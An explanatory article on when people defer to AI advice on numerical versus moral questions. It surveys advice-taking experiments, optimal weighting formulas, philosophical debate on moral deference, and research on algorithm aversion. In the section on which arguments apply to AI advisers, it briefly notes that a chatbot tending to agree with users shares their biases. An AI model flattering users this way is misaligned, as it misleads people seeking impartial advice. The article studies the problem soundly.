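# How deference to AI differs between quantitative questions and value judgments

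## Quantitative questions, value questions and how reliance is measured

Deference to artificial intelligence (AI) means adopting an AI system's answer because the system gave it, rather than because its reasons convinced the user. People ask these systems many kinds of questions, from arithmetic to family quarrels, and researchers in psychology, economics and computer science have studied how far they follow the answers. Many suspect that people defer more readily when a question looks technical or the answer is a number than when the question is about right and wrong. It remains unclear whether they do, what would explain it, and when the deference is a mistake.

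One user asks a chatbot for the total cost of a 20,000 dollar loan at 6 percent annual interest, repaid in equal monthly instalments over five years. The answer is about 23,200 dollars, which anyone can check with a spreadsheet. Another user has found out that a close friend cheated in a professional exam and asks whether to report it. The chatbot can list likely consequences and cite the profession's rules, but no calculation can determine how much loyalty should count against fairness to the other candidates.

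The loan request is a quantitative question, meaning that its answer is a number or that calculation or measurement can settle it. The exam request calls for a value judgment, which is about what is right, fair, good or worth a trade-off and which measurement alone cannot settle. A single request can involve both, and the loan and exam requests also differ in other ways.

### Four properties that often go together

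The reply about the loan contains a number. The question is checkable, meaning that someone who has the correct answer can show that it is correct to someone who did not find it. The task seems objective to most people, and the answer does not rest on a choice between values. The exam question has none of these four properties. Other requests have only some of them, so the properties are distinct, though these two examples make them easy to treat as one.

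| Request | Numbers in the answer | Checkable | Seems objective | Rests on values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost of a loan | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Whether to report a friend | No | No | No | Yes |
| An "integrity" score for an employee | Yes | No | Often | Yes |
| Which country borders Portugal | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Share of income to give to charity | Yes | No | Varies | Yes |
| Level of a stock index next year | Yes | Only afterwards | Depends on the description | No |

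Suppose a personnel system gives an employee 73.4 out of 100 for integrity. To produce that score, someone has to decide whether integrity means keeping every rule or refusing to cover for a dishonest manager, and how many missed deadlines one frank admission outweighs. Calculating the score to a decimal place doesn't settle either question. The border question is the opposite case, because its answer, "Spain", isn't a number but can be confirmed on a map.

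Some AI answers are easier to check than others. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of an AI that is asked whether a maze has a route from entrance to exit. If the AI only answers yes, the user must solve the maze or trust the answer, but if it also highlights the route, the user can trace it in seconds. A highlighted route that runs into a wall, however, does not prove that no other route exists. Psychologists who study groups call the underlying property demonstrability, and link it to the ability of one member with the right answer to a mathematical puzzle to persuade the others. Many factual questions lack it when a decision has to be made. For example, whether a defendant will commit another crime is a matter of fact, but nobody can confirm the answer on the day of the prediction, and a list of the features that influenced the AI does not help.

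Checkable questions also differ in the skills they require. *The Task Space*, a framework for research on teams, points out that a crossword and an algebraic equation both have correct answers, but the crossword requires vocabulary and the equation requires mathematical reasoning. A person might well trust a chatbot with one and not the other.

Whether a task seems objective depends on the person and on how the task is described. *Let the Machine Decide* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) calls tasks "objective" if they involve measurable facts, and "subjective" if they are open to interpretation and rest more on opinion or intuition. In one experiment, participants predicted the future value of a stock index. Some read that share prices depend on numerical indicators, and others read that they depend on feelings and intuition. The right answer was the same for everyone, and only the task's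 apparent objectivity differed. The researchers also made choosing a romantic partner seem more objective by stressing how much quantitative analysis could help.

An experiment that compares a distance estimate with a moral dilemma changes all four properties at once. If people follow the advice on distance more closely, the cause could be the digits, the belief that the advisor may know the right answer, the technical look of the task, or a reluctance to hand over a moral choice. These explanations predict different results. For example, replacing a written appraisal of an employee's integrity with a score adds digits without making the question more checkable. This should raise deference if digits are the cause, but make no difference if checkability is.

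### The judge-advisor experiment

Most laboratory research on advice uses a design called the judge-advisor system, in which the "judge" is the person who decides and the "advisor" is a human or a machine. The judge answers a question alone, sees the advisor's answer, then gives a final answer, which may repeat the first one, copy the advice or differ from both.

*Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System* (Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt, 2025) used a typical version with human advisors. Students estimated the air distance between pairs of European capitals in kilometres and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then saw an earlier participant's estimate for the same pair before giving a second estimate and confidence rating. A control group also answered twice but saw no advice. People sometimes revise a guess merely because someone asks them to think again, and the control group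 lets researchers separate those revisions from the effect of advice.

The usual measure in these experiments is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first answer to the advice that the judge travels:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

A judge who first answers 100, sees advice of 160 and settles on 130 has moved 30 out of a possible 60, so the weight is 0.5. A judge who stays at 100 has a weight of 0, and one who adopts 160 has a weight of 1. Moving away from the advice, say to 90, gives a negative weight, and overshooting it gives a weight above 1.

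The formula fails when the first answer equals the advice, because the denominator is then zero. Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers to detect deepfake*, had to drop 116 of 2,610 rounds for this reason. Students in their experiment at the University of Osaka estimated what proportion of a news article a human had written. A very small gap between the first answer and the advice can also distort an average. If the first answer is 100 and the advice is 102, a judge who ends at 110 for some unrelated reason gets a weight of 5.

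Researchers handle such cases differently. Fu and Hanaki kept negative values. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a study of forecasting, excluded rounds in which the advice and the first forecast were less than five units apart, and truncated the remaining ratios to the range from 0 to 1. This gave a weight of 0.41 for advice from a "personal AI". The study also calculated a pooled weight for the same type of advice, which was 0.55. A gap of that size between two experiments may therefore come at least partly from how the weights were calculated, rather than from how participants behaved.

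Average weights can obscure differences in how people use advice. Himmelstein (2022) reanalysed three studies of advice-taking and found that in each, the weights people gave to advice clustered at 0 (ignoring it), at 1 (copying it) and somewhere in between. An average of 0.5 could therefore mean that everyone split the difference, or that half ignored the advisor and half copied the answer. The second case would be more troubling for anyone worried about deference.

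### Why moral studies use other measures

The formula needs three numbers on one scale, but a verdict such as "report a friend" or "keep quiet" is not a number, and there is no halfway point between the two. If a researcher codes "report" as 1 and "keep quiet" as 0, the weight of advice is undefined for everyone whose first verdict matched the advice, and it is either 0 or 1 for everyone else. Its average is then the share of initial dissenters who switched. For questions with a fixed set of answers, researchers therefore tend to report a switch fraction, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines as how often people change their first answer to adopt the AI's. This applies to factual yes-or-no questions as much as to moral ones.

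Other studies use ratings. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) gave participants everyday dilemmas, such as whether to sell a laptop to an uncle for the agreed $200 after learning that it would fetch $300 online. Participants answered on a slider without visible numbers, which the researchers scored from −50 (the selfish option) to 50 (the altruistic one). In the second of three studies, participants answered before and after receiving advice, and their answers changed by an average of 18.5 points.

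The advice was a paragraph of argument with no position on the slider, so a researcher would have to invent one to convert that change into a weight of advice. The result would depend on the position chosen. A participant who starts at 20 and ends at 1.5 after reading the case for selling online would have a weight of 18.5/70, or about 0.26, if the advice were placed at −50. If it were placed at −10, a mild preference for selling online, the weight would be 18.5/30, or about 0.62.

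Scales also differ between moral studies. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military cadets, reports how far the median answer moved on a five-point scale. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports Cohen's *d*, which divides the average change by the spread of the scores. A large *d* can therefore reflect a large change in people's views or a small change that nearly everyone shared.

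Some moral experiments do not record a first answer. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) asked participants whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that will otherwise kill five people. Participants read advice either for or against pushing before they gave any verdict, and the effect of the advice is the difference between the two groups. With reasoned advice from ChatGPT, 70 percent of those who read advice in favour judged the push to be right, compared with 27 percent of those who read advice against it. This shows that advice moved people on average, but not which people changed their minds. Without a group that received no advice, the experiment also cannot show how much of the 43-point difference came from each recommendation.

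The weight of 0.59 that Fu and Hanaki found for ChatGPT's estimates and the gap of 43 percentage points in the bridge dilemma are on different scales, so comparing them can't show whether people defer more on numbers than on morals. Studies can be compared on differences measured within each one, such as whether the same advice moves people more when it bears an AI's name than when it bears a person's. Researchers speak of algorithm appreciation when people give the same advice more weight because it is said to come from an algorithm, and of algorithm aversion when they prefer human judgment even though the algorithm is at least as good. These comparisons are useful, but they concern the source of the advice. To learn how the type of question affects deference, an experimenter has to vary the question and keep the measure fixed.

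Payment for accuracy is another difference. Fu and Hanaki picked one of each student's answers at random and paid up to 2,300 yen for it, less 0.3 yen times the square of the error, so a 50-point error cost 750 yen. Such a rule needs a true answer to measure the error against, so it can't be used for the exam dilemma. Participants in moral experiments can usually follow or refuse the advice without losing money, which may explain some of the difference between the two literatures.

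### Trust, agreement, reliance and deference

Questionnaires are cheaper to run than judge-advisor experiments, and many studies just ask people how much they trust an AI. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour. Reliance here means acting on or adopting an AI's output, whatever the reason. The trust people report may therefore not match their reliance. A clerk may have to use a system they distrust, and someone may report great trust in a chatbot that mostly repeats their own opinions.

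Stated trust and actual reliance are only loosely related. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between participants' stated trust and their tendency to follow the AI's recommendations, so trust accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in following. Landes and colleagues found that participants rated a human philosopher as more reliable than an AI, but the advice influenced them equally whether it was attributed to the philosopher or the AI. Doubts about AI as a moral guide expressed in a survey are therefore weak evidence that people will resist its moral advice.

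People's answers also depend on whether they imagine the AI advising them or acting for them, so "Would you trust an AI with this?" is too vague a question to cover both. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, offered participants three AI advisors for imagined tasks. Participants rejected all three in 12 percent of choices when the advisor would only be consulted, and in 38 percent when it would act on their behalf.

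Behaviour can also be misleading if the record contains only the outcome. Suppose an official decides 1,000 cases with the help of a risk score, a number or category that a statistical tool assigns to a person to express how likely some outcome is. The official's decision agrees with the score in 950 cases, or 95 percent. The official may have reached the same view in all 950 from the file alone, so that the score changed nothing. Or the official may have agreed unaided in only 800 cases and switched to match the score in 150 of the other 200, a switch rate of 75 percent. Only a record of the official's view before the score appeared can distinguish the two possibilities.

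Raees and Papangelis warn that the agreement fraction, the share of decisions that match the AI's advice, counts both people who adopted the advice and people who already agreed with it. In 20 of the 22 papers they reviewed, people answered first and then saw the advice. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) asked participants for a yes-or-no prediction about a person and a confidence rating, both before and after the AI's advice, so an increase in confidence was recorded even when the answer stayed the same.

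However, people who open a chatbot often have no answer yet, and that may be why they opened it. An experiment that requires a first answer measures how people revise an opinion, which may differ from how they form one. The bridge experiment is closer to ordinary use in this respect, despite what it leaves out.

A change of answer also doesn't show why the person changed it. Landes and colleagues distinguish between a person who believes a physicist about exotic states of matter because the physicist seems to know, and a person who decides against buying a mountain bike after a friend points out that the commute is flat and paved. The first person defers, while the second has weighed a reason and could defend the decision without mentioning the friend. Mixed cases are common, since a reason can be more persuasive because of who gave it.

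When the advice is a bare number, such as the distance between two capitals, there is no argument to weigh, and people who move towards it do so because an advisor gave it. Chatbots usually give reasons with their moral advice. Park and colleagues describe a parent who must choose between a promotion and more time with the children. An AI could recommend the family time because being present is how one cares for children, or because turning down this promotion leaves the parent free for a bigger offer later. A parent who takes the recommendation but rejects the career argument has relied on the AI in the broad sense, though they may be acting on their own reasons.

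Experimenters can test whether an AI's reasons change people's judgments by removing them. If a recommendation without reasons shifts judgments as much as one with reasons, the reasons probably did not cause the shift. The trolley experiment and the third study by Landes and colleagues both use this logic. Such a result suggests deference, but deference can be sensible, as when someone who cannot calculate compound interest accepts a reliable system's figure for a loan. It is unwarranted when neither the AI's accuracy nor the nature of the question justifies it.

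## When following an AI is unwarranted

On checkable questions, how much reliance on an AI is justified depends mainly on how accurate it is compared with the user. A driver whose guesses at arrival times are often fifteen minutes off should accept the estimate of a navigation app that is usually within two. For numerical estimates, this comparison gives an exact weight of advice, but only under strict conditions.

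### The best weight for a numerical estimate

Suppose a person and an AI estimate the same quantity. Their errors are unbiased, meaning that neither tends to guess too high or too low, and independent, meaning that the error of one is no clue to the error of the other. The standard deviation of the errors, a measure of their typical size, is h for the human and a for the AI. If the person gives the AI's estimate a weight of w, the expected squared error of the final answer is

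(1 − w)²h² + w²a²

A larger w reduces the part of the error that comes from the person and increases the part that comes from the AI. The sum is smallest when

w = h² / (h² + a²)

When h is 20, the best weight is 400/(400 + 100), or 0.8, if a is 10, and 400/(400 + 1,600), or 0.2, if a is 40. The table shows the typical error of the final answer (the square root of the expected squared error) when h is 20.

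| Weight on the AI's estimate | Typical error if a = 10 | Typical error if a = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignoring it) | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 0.2 | 16.1 | 17.9 |
| 0.5 | 11.2 | 22.4 |
| 0.8 | 8.9 | 32.2 |
| 1 (copying it) | 10.0 | 40.0 |

A person who gives the AI's estimate a weight of 0.5 relies too little on the accurate AI and too much on the inaccurate one. Copying the accurate AI outright, or ignoring the inaccurate one, would serve them better. Heavy reliance on numerical advice is therefore not a fault in itself, and we can't judge whether an observed weight is excessive without knowing something about h and a. Fu and Hanaki found that students gave ChatGPT's estimates an average weight of 0.59, which would be optimal if ChatGPT's errors were about 17 percent smaller than the students' own.

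The formula fails when the person and the AI share errors, perhaps because both learned from the same mistaken source. Averaging works by cancelling errors in opposite directions, so it can't remove shared ones. If r is the correlation between the two sets of errors, the best weight on the AI's estimate becomes (h² − rha) / (h² + a² − 2rha). With a correlation of 0.5, this weight rises from 0.8 to 1 for the accurate AI and falls from 0.2 to 0 for the inaccurate one, so in both cases the person should use only the more reliable estimate.

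Bias also lowers the weight a person should give the AI. Suppose the accurate AI, with a standard deviation of 10, overestimates by 30 on average. Its expected squared error rises from 100 to 1,000 (100 + 900), and the best weight on its estimate for a person with an h of 20 falls from 0.8 to about 0.29. Someone who knows the size of the bias can subtract 30 from each estimate and go back to 0.8.

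But users often don't know how accurate the AI is. If a is equally likely to be 10 or 40, the best weight is 0.32, well below the midpoint of the best weights for those two values (0.8 and 0.2), because squaring makes large errors count for more. An AI's accuracy can also vary between topics, so a good average record may be a poor guide to its accuracy on a particular question. It seems fair to judge people's reliance on an AI by what they could have known when they answered. A person who gives a weight of 0.8 to an AI with a good record on similar questions has not made a mistake merely because one estimate turns out badly.

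There is no midpoint between yes and no, so the best policy can be more extreme. Suppose a person is right 70 percent of the time, an AI is right 90 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. In 100 questions they will disagree on about 34, and the AI will be right on 27 of those. If the person can't tell which 7 the AI got wrong, the best policy is to switch to the AI's answer every time they disagree, even though about a fifth of the switches will be wrong. When an answer is easy to check, as with the loan and the spreadsheet, the person doesn't need to defer at all.

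### What moral deference may cost

All of this measures error against a true answer. Nobody can supply one for the exam dilemma, and some philosophers doubt that one exists. Philosophers who debate moral deference, however, often grant that moral questions have true answers and that some people are better at finding them. They disagree about whether something is still wrong with taking those people's word for it.

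In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, the philosopher Howell (2012) imagines an app that answers moral questions the way Google Maps answers questions about routes. It seems reasonable to rely on Google Maps to get around New York, but relying on Google Morals to decide whether to eat a steak seems wrong to Howell, even if users know it is reliable.

How wrong deference seems depends on what the user takes from the adviser. Howell sees little problem with "empirical" deference, as when someone accepts that eating meat is wrong because an expert knows how much animals suffer. "Derivative" deference is somewhat more troubling. For example, a person who values both honesty and respect for their parents might ask a priest which matters more when the parents ask whether they raised their children well. The most troubling kind is "foundational" deference, in which the person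 adopts a basic value they did not hold before.

A chatbot can invite all three kinds of deference in one reply about the exam by reporting what the profession's rules require, applying the user's own ranking of loyalty and fairness, and telling the user how much loyalty ought to count. In *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors*, Queloz (2025) argues against building an adviser around each user's values, an approach that might seem to avoid foundational deference. The argument is that truths do not all fit into one system, which Queloz thinks limits general-purpose moral advisers too.

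Alison Hills, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that the problem with moral deference is a lack of understanding. *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) discusses "pure" moral testimony, a moral claim that comes without reasons. Someone who hears from a trustworthy friend that eating meat is wrong may come to know that it is wrong without understanding why. For Hills, a person who understands why a claim is true can follow an explanation of it and explain it in their own words. They can also draw the conclusion from the reasons and give the reasons for the conclusion, including in similar cases that are new to them. A user who reports a friend for cheating on a test only because a chatbot recommended it may not know what to do about a colleague who cheated on a less important one.

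Hills also connects understanding with the moral worth of actions. A shopkeeper who gives the right change only because someone said it was right has done the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right.

The blog post *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) grants that understanding matters and that testimony provides knowledge at best, but concludes only that relying on testimony is often less than ideal. Relying on it can still be the best choice available. Hills accepts a version of this point. A temperate person stops at one glass of wine, but someone who knows they won't stop at one shouldn't copy them. Similarly, people with poor moral judgment may do better to find someone who can tell them what to do.

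Howell suspects that deference leaves out more than understanding. He imagines Urkel, who knows moral theory thoroughly but has no moral intuitions. Urkel asks the app whether causing needless pain is bad, then reasons flawlessly from the answer. Howell also imagines Ursula, who is poor at explaining moral reasons but reliably does the right thing and has the appropriate feelings about it. Ursula seems more admirable, even though Urkel understands more.

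According to Howell, Urkel lacks a connection between his moral beliefs and the rest of his character. A person can learn from an adviser that suffering is bad without caring about suffering or noticing that the new belief conflicts with older ones. The fault is in the person rather than in the act of deferring, which may still be the right thing to do.

Hills replies that beliefs from a person's own intuition can be just as isolated, and that trusting a reliable adviser may be the first step towards a belief that does fit. This reply is fair because Howell's argument relies partly on a prediction about how people absorb advice. His examples illustrate the possible loss, but they aren't evidence of how often it occurs.

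### The case for deferring

Paulina Sliwa argues in *In defense of moral testimony* (2012) that taking moral advice is ordinary and usually sensible. She describes a couple who wonder whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more towards their wedding. The couple will save money if the answer is yes, so they have reason to distrust their own judgment and ask a friend. More reflection might only help them explain the friend's advice away.

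People may also defer because someone else is better at seeing fine moral distinctions. Sliwa compares this skill to reading X-rays, which takes practice on many images. A person who grew up with many siblings may have had more practice at noticing unfairness, and a student from a minority group may be better than white classmates at telling whether a joke is racist. A doctor who asks a colleague to read a friend's X-ray defers for the same reasons, out of worry about bias and respect for the colleague's better eye.

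Sliwa argues that the examples that make moral deference look bad have other faults. In one, a man phones a friend to ask whether he should save a drowning child at the cost of his new suit. It is disturbing that he doesn't know, but given that he doesn't, he is right to ask. In another, a woman becomes convinced that eating meat is wrong because a friend says so. The problem is that thoughtful people disagree about this, and an equally reliable friend could have told her the opposite. An owner who trusts one expert about a disputed Monet makes the same mistake. Other people ask for advice so that they can blame the adviser later, which is no better when the question is about laboratory data.

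These explanations cover many cases but probably not all. Knutzen, in *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, gives the example of someone who learns from another person that hunting arctic foxes to extinction is wrong. It seems disappointing if they still believe this twenty years later only because they were told, though nobody would mind if they still relied on the same source for the colour of the foxes' coats. The example doesn't depend on an ulterior motive or on much controversy, and the person's initial ignorance matters less than their twenty years without further thought.

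Enoch (2014) argues in *A defense of moral deference* that people have a duty to minimise the risk of acting wrongly, other things being equal, so they sometimes have a duty to defer to someone who is more likely to be right. For example, a manager might have to decide today whether to pass on a confidential complaint. The manager expects to judge such cases correctly six times in ten, and has good reason to think that a colleague would do so nine times in ten. If the manager decides alone for the sake of moral growth, the person who complained bears the extra risk of a wrong decision.

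This is a strong reply to Hills and Howell when a mistake would harm someone else, because the loss of understanding mainly affects the person who defers, while a wrong decision may harm someone who had no say in it. The reply is weaker when the choice mostly affects the chooser, or when there is time to think. Enoch also takes the unease about deference seriously. *Moral Deference* traces it to the emotions that usually accompany moral judgments, which are directed at the particular thing that is wrong, such as a person's pain, rather than at wrongness in general. Someone who defers may know that an act is wrong without knowing what there is to be upset about.

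Knutzen takes a middle position that fits both the manager and the foxes. Knutzen holds that adults should presumptively think for themselves about moral questions, but that urgency or another person's better judgment can override this presumption. Someone who defers under pressure should normally return to the question later, unless the time would be better spent on something else that matters morally. The presumption doesn't apply to questions of fact, and a person can go on trusting a good source on those indefinitely.

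### Which arguments apply to an AI adviser

The arguments about understanding and character concern the person who defers, so they apply whether the adviser is a priest or a chatbot. Howell illustrates this with cases that involve no adviser. A person might learn from a future brain scanner what someone else believes, or lose their moral convictions through brain damage and then discover that they used to think abortion wrong. Adopting the belief on that basis alone still seems problematic. Long-term dependence may be a greater danger with a chatbot, because it can answer a dozen moral questions a day for years and few friends would do that.

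Chatbots usually give reasons, which weakens the objection from understanding. Sliwa points out that a friend who says an act is wrong because it is cruel passes on the explanation along with the verdict. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* likewise argues that testimony can be a source of moral understanding when it is cooperative rather than mainly deferential. A chatbot's explanation can help in the same way, but only if the user thinks it through. Users may not do this, since Landes and colleagues found that an AI's recommendations were no more persuasive with good reasons than with none.

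The arguments for deferring apply to an AI only if it is more likely to be right than the user. There was little reason to think this of early language models. In Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar recalls that even minimal moral competence seemed hopeless before developers began training models to follow instructions. Since then, according to *Scientific American*, two studies have concluded that the best models' moral advice is at least as good as that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes an ethics column for *The New York Times*. In one study, students, ethics experts and 100 people recruited online saw no significant difference in value between Appiah's advice and GPT-4's. GPT-4 is an OpenAI model much weaker than today's.

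These results undermine the assumption that a machine must give poor moral advice. But the judges rated how valuable the advice seemed, and advice can seem valuable because it is tactful and well written. There was no answer key, so the studies provide no equivalent of a, the AI's typical error.

The philosopher Sarah McGrath has argued that moral experts are hard to identify because nobody has independent access to the moral facts. Sliwa replies that people have no independent access to mathematical facts either, and must use their own reasoning to judge a mathematician's. They can ask an adviser related questions and see whether the answers are sensible, and a user can do the same with a chatbot. The comparison is limited, though, because mathematicians who disagree can usually find the faulty step in a proof, and there may be no such step when people disagree about how much loyalty matters.

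Landes and colleagues think that deferring to a language model is especially inappropriate because statistical patterns in language, rather than any concern for truth, drive its output. This is not a convincing argument about accuracy on its own, since a calculator has no concern for truth either, and people rightly trust it because it has a record of correct answers. The lack of concern for truth matters more for value judgments, where such a record is hard to establish and people often rely on an adviser's sincerity and good will instead.

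Whether an AI can correct for a user's bias depends on how it is built and what the user reveals. A chatbot advising the couple about their wedding may look impartial because it has no money at stake, but it has only their side of the story. If it also tends to agree with users, it will share the bias they wanted to escape. This is the moral counterpart of correlated errors in a numerical estimate. Errors can also be correlated between users. If a thousand people ask the same model whether eating meat is wrong, they may all get the same answer, whereas a thousand friends would have given them various answers. Their later agreement would therefore be poor evidence that the answer is right.

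An AI also lacks the personal history that Sliwa thinks helps explain why some people judge better than others. Scientific American's *Please Don't Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* describes a speed-dating study that illustrates the value of experience. Students predicted how their own dates would go more accurately after reading another student's account of the experience than after reading their date's profile. A chatbot has no life of its own to draw on, but its training data contain many accounts by people who do. Sliwa's argument requires only that an adviser be reliable on the question at hand, so an AI's lack of lived experience is a reason to doubt its advice but doesn't rule out following it.

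Some benefits of deferring require a person to defer to. Knutzen notes that some defenders of moral deference value it because it builds trust in close relationships, or because it gives due weight to people whom others have unfairly disbelieved. A man who accepts his female friends' judgment that a remark was sexist may be right to do so partly because it gives their word due weight, which asking a chatbot would not do. People who seek moral advice also often want intimacy more than instruction, according to the article on ChatGPT.

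The same rate of deference to an AI can be justified for a quantitative question and unjustified for a value judgment. Suppose users who disagree with a chatbot adopt its answer 60 percent of the time, both on the cost of a loan and on whether to report a friend. If the chatbot is almost always right about loans, the users follow it too rarely on cost, even if they never look at the calculation. On reporting a friend, the same rate may be unobjectionable if the chatbot mentioned a consideration that the users had missed and now find convincing. Their deference was unwarranted if they switched only because the chatbot recommended it, with no urgent need to decide and no good reason to think its judgment better than their own.

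## How the kind of task changes trust in AI advice

Research on machine advice began with numerical questions and with people who followed the advice too little. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared statistical formulas with human judges at predicting outcomes such as grades and parole violations. The formulas did better, and a later review of 136 studies found they were about 10 percent more accurate on average. Many clinical psychologists refused to believe Meehl. Colleagues retold this story for decades, and the idea that people distrust algorithms became accepted wisdom, though hardly anyone had tested it.

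In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tested one possible cause, that people give up on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Their five studies had almost 2,400 participants. In the first, participants played a business school admissions officer and predicted how well real students had done, as a percentile of their class. The researchers had defined success by giving equal weight to grades, classmates' respect, the prestige of the first employer and progress at work. That definition involves a value judgment, but participants only had to predict the resulting number. A statistical model made its own predictions from the same facts about each student.

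Some participants first made 15 practice forecasts and saw how accurate they were, some saw the model's results, some saw both, and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid based on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students, earning a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even though its forecasts were more accurate and even if they had seen it outperform them in the practice rounds.

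On a five-point scale, average confidence in the model was 3.04 among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's results. Confidence in human forecasts did not fall significantly when people saw their own mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues compare this difference to a driver who dismisses their own bad choice of route but stops using a navigation device after it makes the same mistake.

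The model's mistakes were easy to notice. In the practice rounds, its forecasts missed by 23 percentiles on average, compared with 27 for the participants' forecasts, and more than four in five of its paid forecasts missed by more than five percentiles. In two other studies, participants ranked US states by their number of departing airline passengers. The model's errors were about half as large as the participants', but seeing its results still made them less willing to use it.

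Participants had to stake all their pay on one forecaster, so the studies measured a forced choice rather than a weight of advice. If the two forecasters' errors in the first study were unbiased and independent, participants would have done best by giving the model a weight of about 0.57, which the design did not allow. Still, both tasks were quantitative and people turned away from the more accurate source on both, which shows that a numerical answer and a known outcome are not enough to make people defer.

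### The same advice under two labels

In these studies, participants avoided the model only after they had seen it make mistakes. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that participants who had seen no results either preferred the model or chose the two forecasters about equally often. Later researchers still often cited the studies as proof that people avoid algorithms in general.

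Their own experiments mostly used the judge-advisor design without showing participants the advisor's track record. In the first three experiments, the advice was an average of many people's estimates, so the researchers could truthfully attribute the same number either to people or to an algorithm.

| Task | Participants | Weight on "algorithm" advice | Weight on "people" advice |
|---|---|---|---|
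| Guess how heavy a man is from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Forecast a song's position in the charts | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predict how one stranger would rate another as a date | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

In the dating task, participants read a description of a woman called Julia or a man called Mike, then looked at a photograph of a possible date. They predicted, on scales from 1 to 100, how attractive and how funny Julia or Mike would find this person and how much the two would enjoy dinner together. The advantage of the algorithm label was almost as large as in the other two tasks, and measured by Cohen's *d* it was slightly larger than in the photograph task (0.44 against 0.42). It should have disappeared here if people trusted machines with numbers and humans with feelings.

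Specialists did not expect this result. Logg and colleagues showed the dating materials to 119 researchers, mostly from a society for the study of judgment and decision making, and offered a prize for accurate predictions. On average, the researchers expected participants to give human advice 0.14 more weight than algorithmic advice.

This result is less surprising given that the experiment expressed attraction as a score out of 100. Participants were also predicting what Julia or Mike would feel, which is a question of fact, and the answer did not affect their own love lives. The human advice came from 48 anonymous people rather than a friend or a professional matchmaker. The experiment shows that an emotional subject is not enough to remove the appeal of an algorithm. It does not show what would happen if the advice came in words or concerned the participant's own partner.

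People are more likely to choose an algorithm's estimate over another person's than over their own. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues borrowed the airline task and asked participants which estimate should determine their pay. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88 percent chose the algorithm's, compared with 66 percent when the alternative was their own. Both groups were about equally confident in the algorithm, so the difference came from people having more confidence in themselves than in a stranger.

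Professional confidence may have a similar effect. The researchers gave the photograph and three forecasting questions to 301 members of the public and 70 people who worked in US national security. One forecast was the probability that Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017. Members of the public gave algorithmic advice more weight than human advice. The professionals, who made forecasts more often in their jobs, gave little weight to either. When the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's because they made so little use of it.

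People can prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still rely on it too little. In a further experiment with 671 participants, the advice came either from one earlier participant or from an algorithm that drew on the estimates of 314. If everybody is equally accurate and their errors are unbiased and independent, the best weight to give the advice is 0.5 for a single person and more than 0.99 for an average of 314. Participants gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34, so they relied more on the algorithm but fell further short of the best weight for it.

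### Making a task look objective

All of these experiments used questions with numerical answers, so they are a poor guide to other kinds of question. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) compared a wider range of tasks in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, with four laboratory studies of more than 1,400 participants and two field studies of more than 56,000.

In one study, participants rated how much they trusted humans or algorithms with 26 tasks. They trusted algorithms more with tasks that seemed objective. They considered algorithms better than human experts at analysing data and giving directions, but worse at hiring employees and recommending romantic partners.

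This pattern fits the idea that people defer more when a question looks technical, but the tasks differ in other ways. Castelo and colleagues found that people also trust algorithms more when they are familiar with them and when less is at stake. Most people have followed directions from a phone for years, but few have let a program choose their staff, and a wrong turn usually does less harm than a poor choice of spouse.

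Subjective tasks in this sense also differ from value judgments. Recommending a partner, for example, involves predicting who will get on with whom and knowing something about the person's tastes. Low trust in algorithms for dating is therefore only indirect evidence about how people treat moral advice, which other researchers have studied directly.

Trust ratings may also depend on the term used for the machine in the questionnaire. When Logg and colleagues asked 226 people to define an algorithm, 42 percent described it as mathematics, an equation or a calculation. The word may make such people think of a tool for objective tasks, while a chatbot that writes poems and comforts its users may not.

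*Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) reports a version of the 26-task study with language models as the participants. All the models stated more trust in humans than in algorithms, by average margins of about 5 to 31 points. They rated an "expert algorithm" higher than a plain "algorithm", and an "LLM agent" (large language model agent) lower. The ratings came from models, several of them now old, so they don't show how people would respond to the same change of wording. But they are a reason not to assume that findings about "algorithms" carry over to chatbots.

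A better test keeps the task the same and changes only how objective it seems. The stock-index experiment did this by presenting share prices as a matter of either numbers or intuition. It also varied what participants were told about algorithms. Some read that algorithms can create art and music and understand emotions, which most people think of as human abilities.

Among participants who had not read that algorithms can handle intuition and emotion, describing the stock market as a matter of intuition reduced reliance on the algorithm to a score of 0.22, compared with 0.36 to 0.41 in the other three groups. The description of the market made almost no difference to participants who believed that algorithms had these abilities. If a technical description were enough to make people defer, it should have affected them too. The result makes more sense if people ask whether the algorithm has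 the skills the task requires. They can conclude that it does either when the market is described as a matter of numbers or when the algorithm is described as good with emotions.

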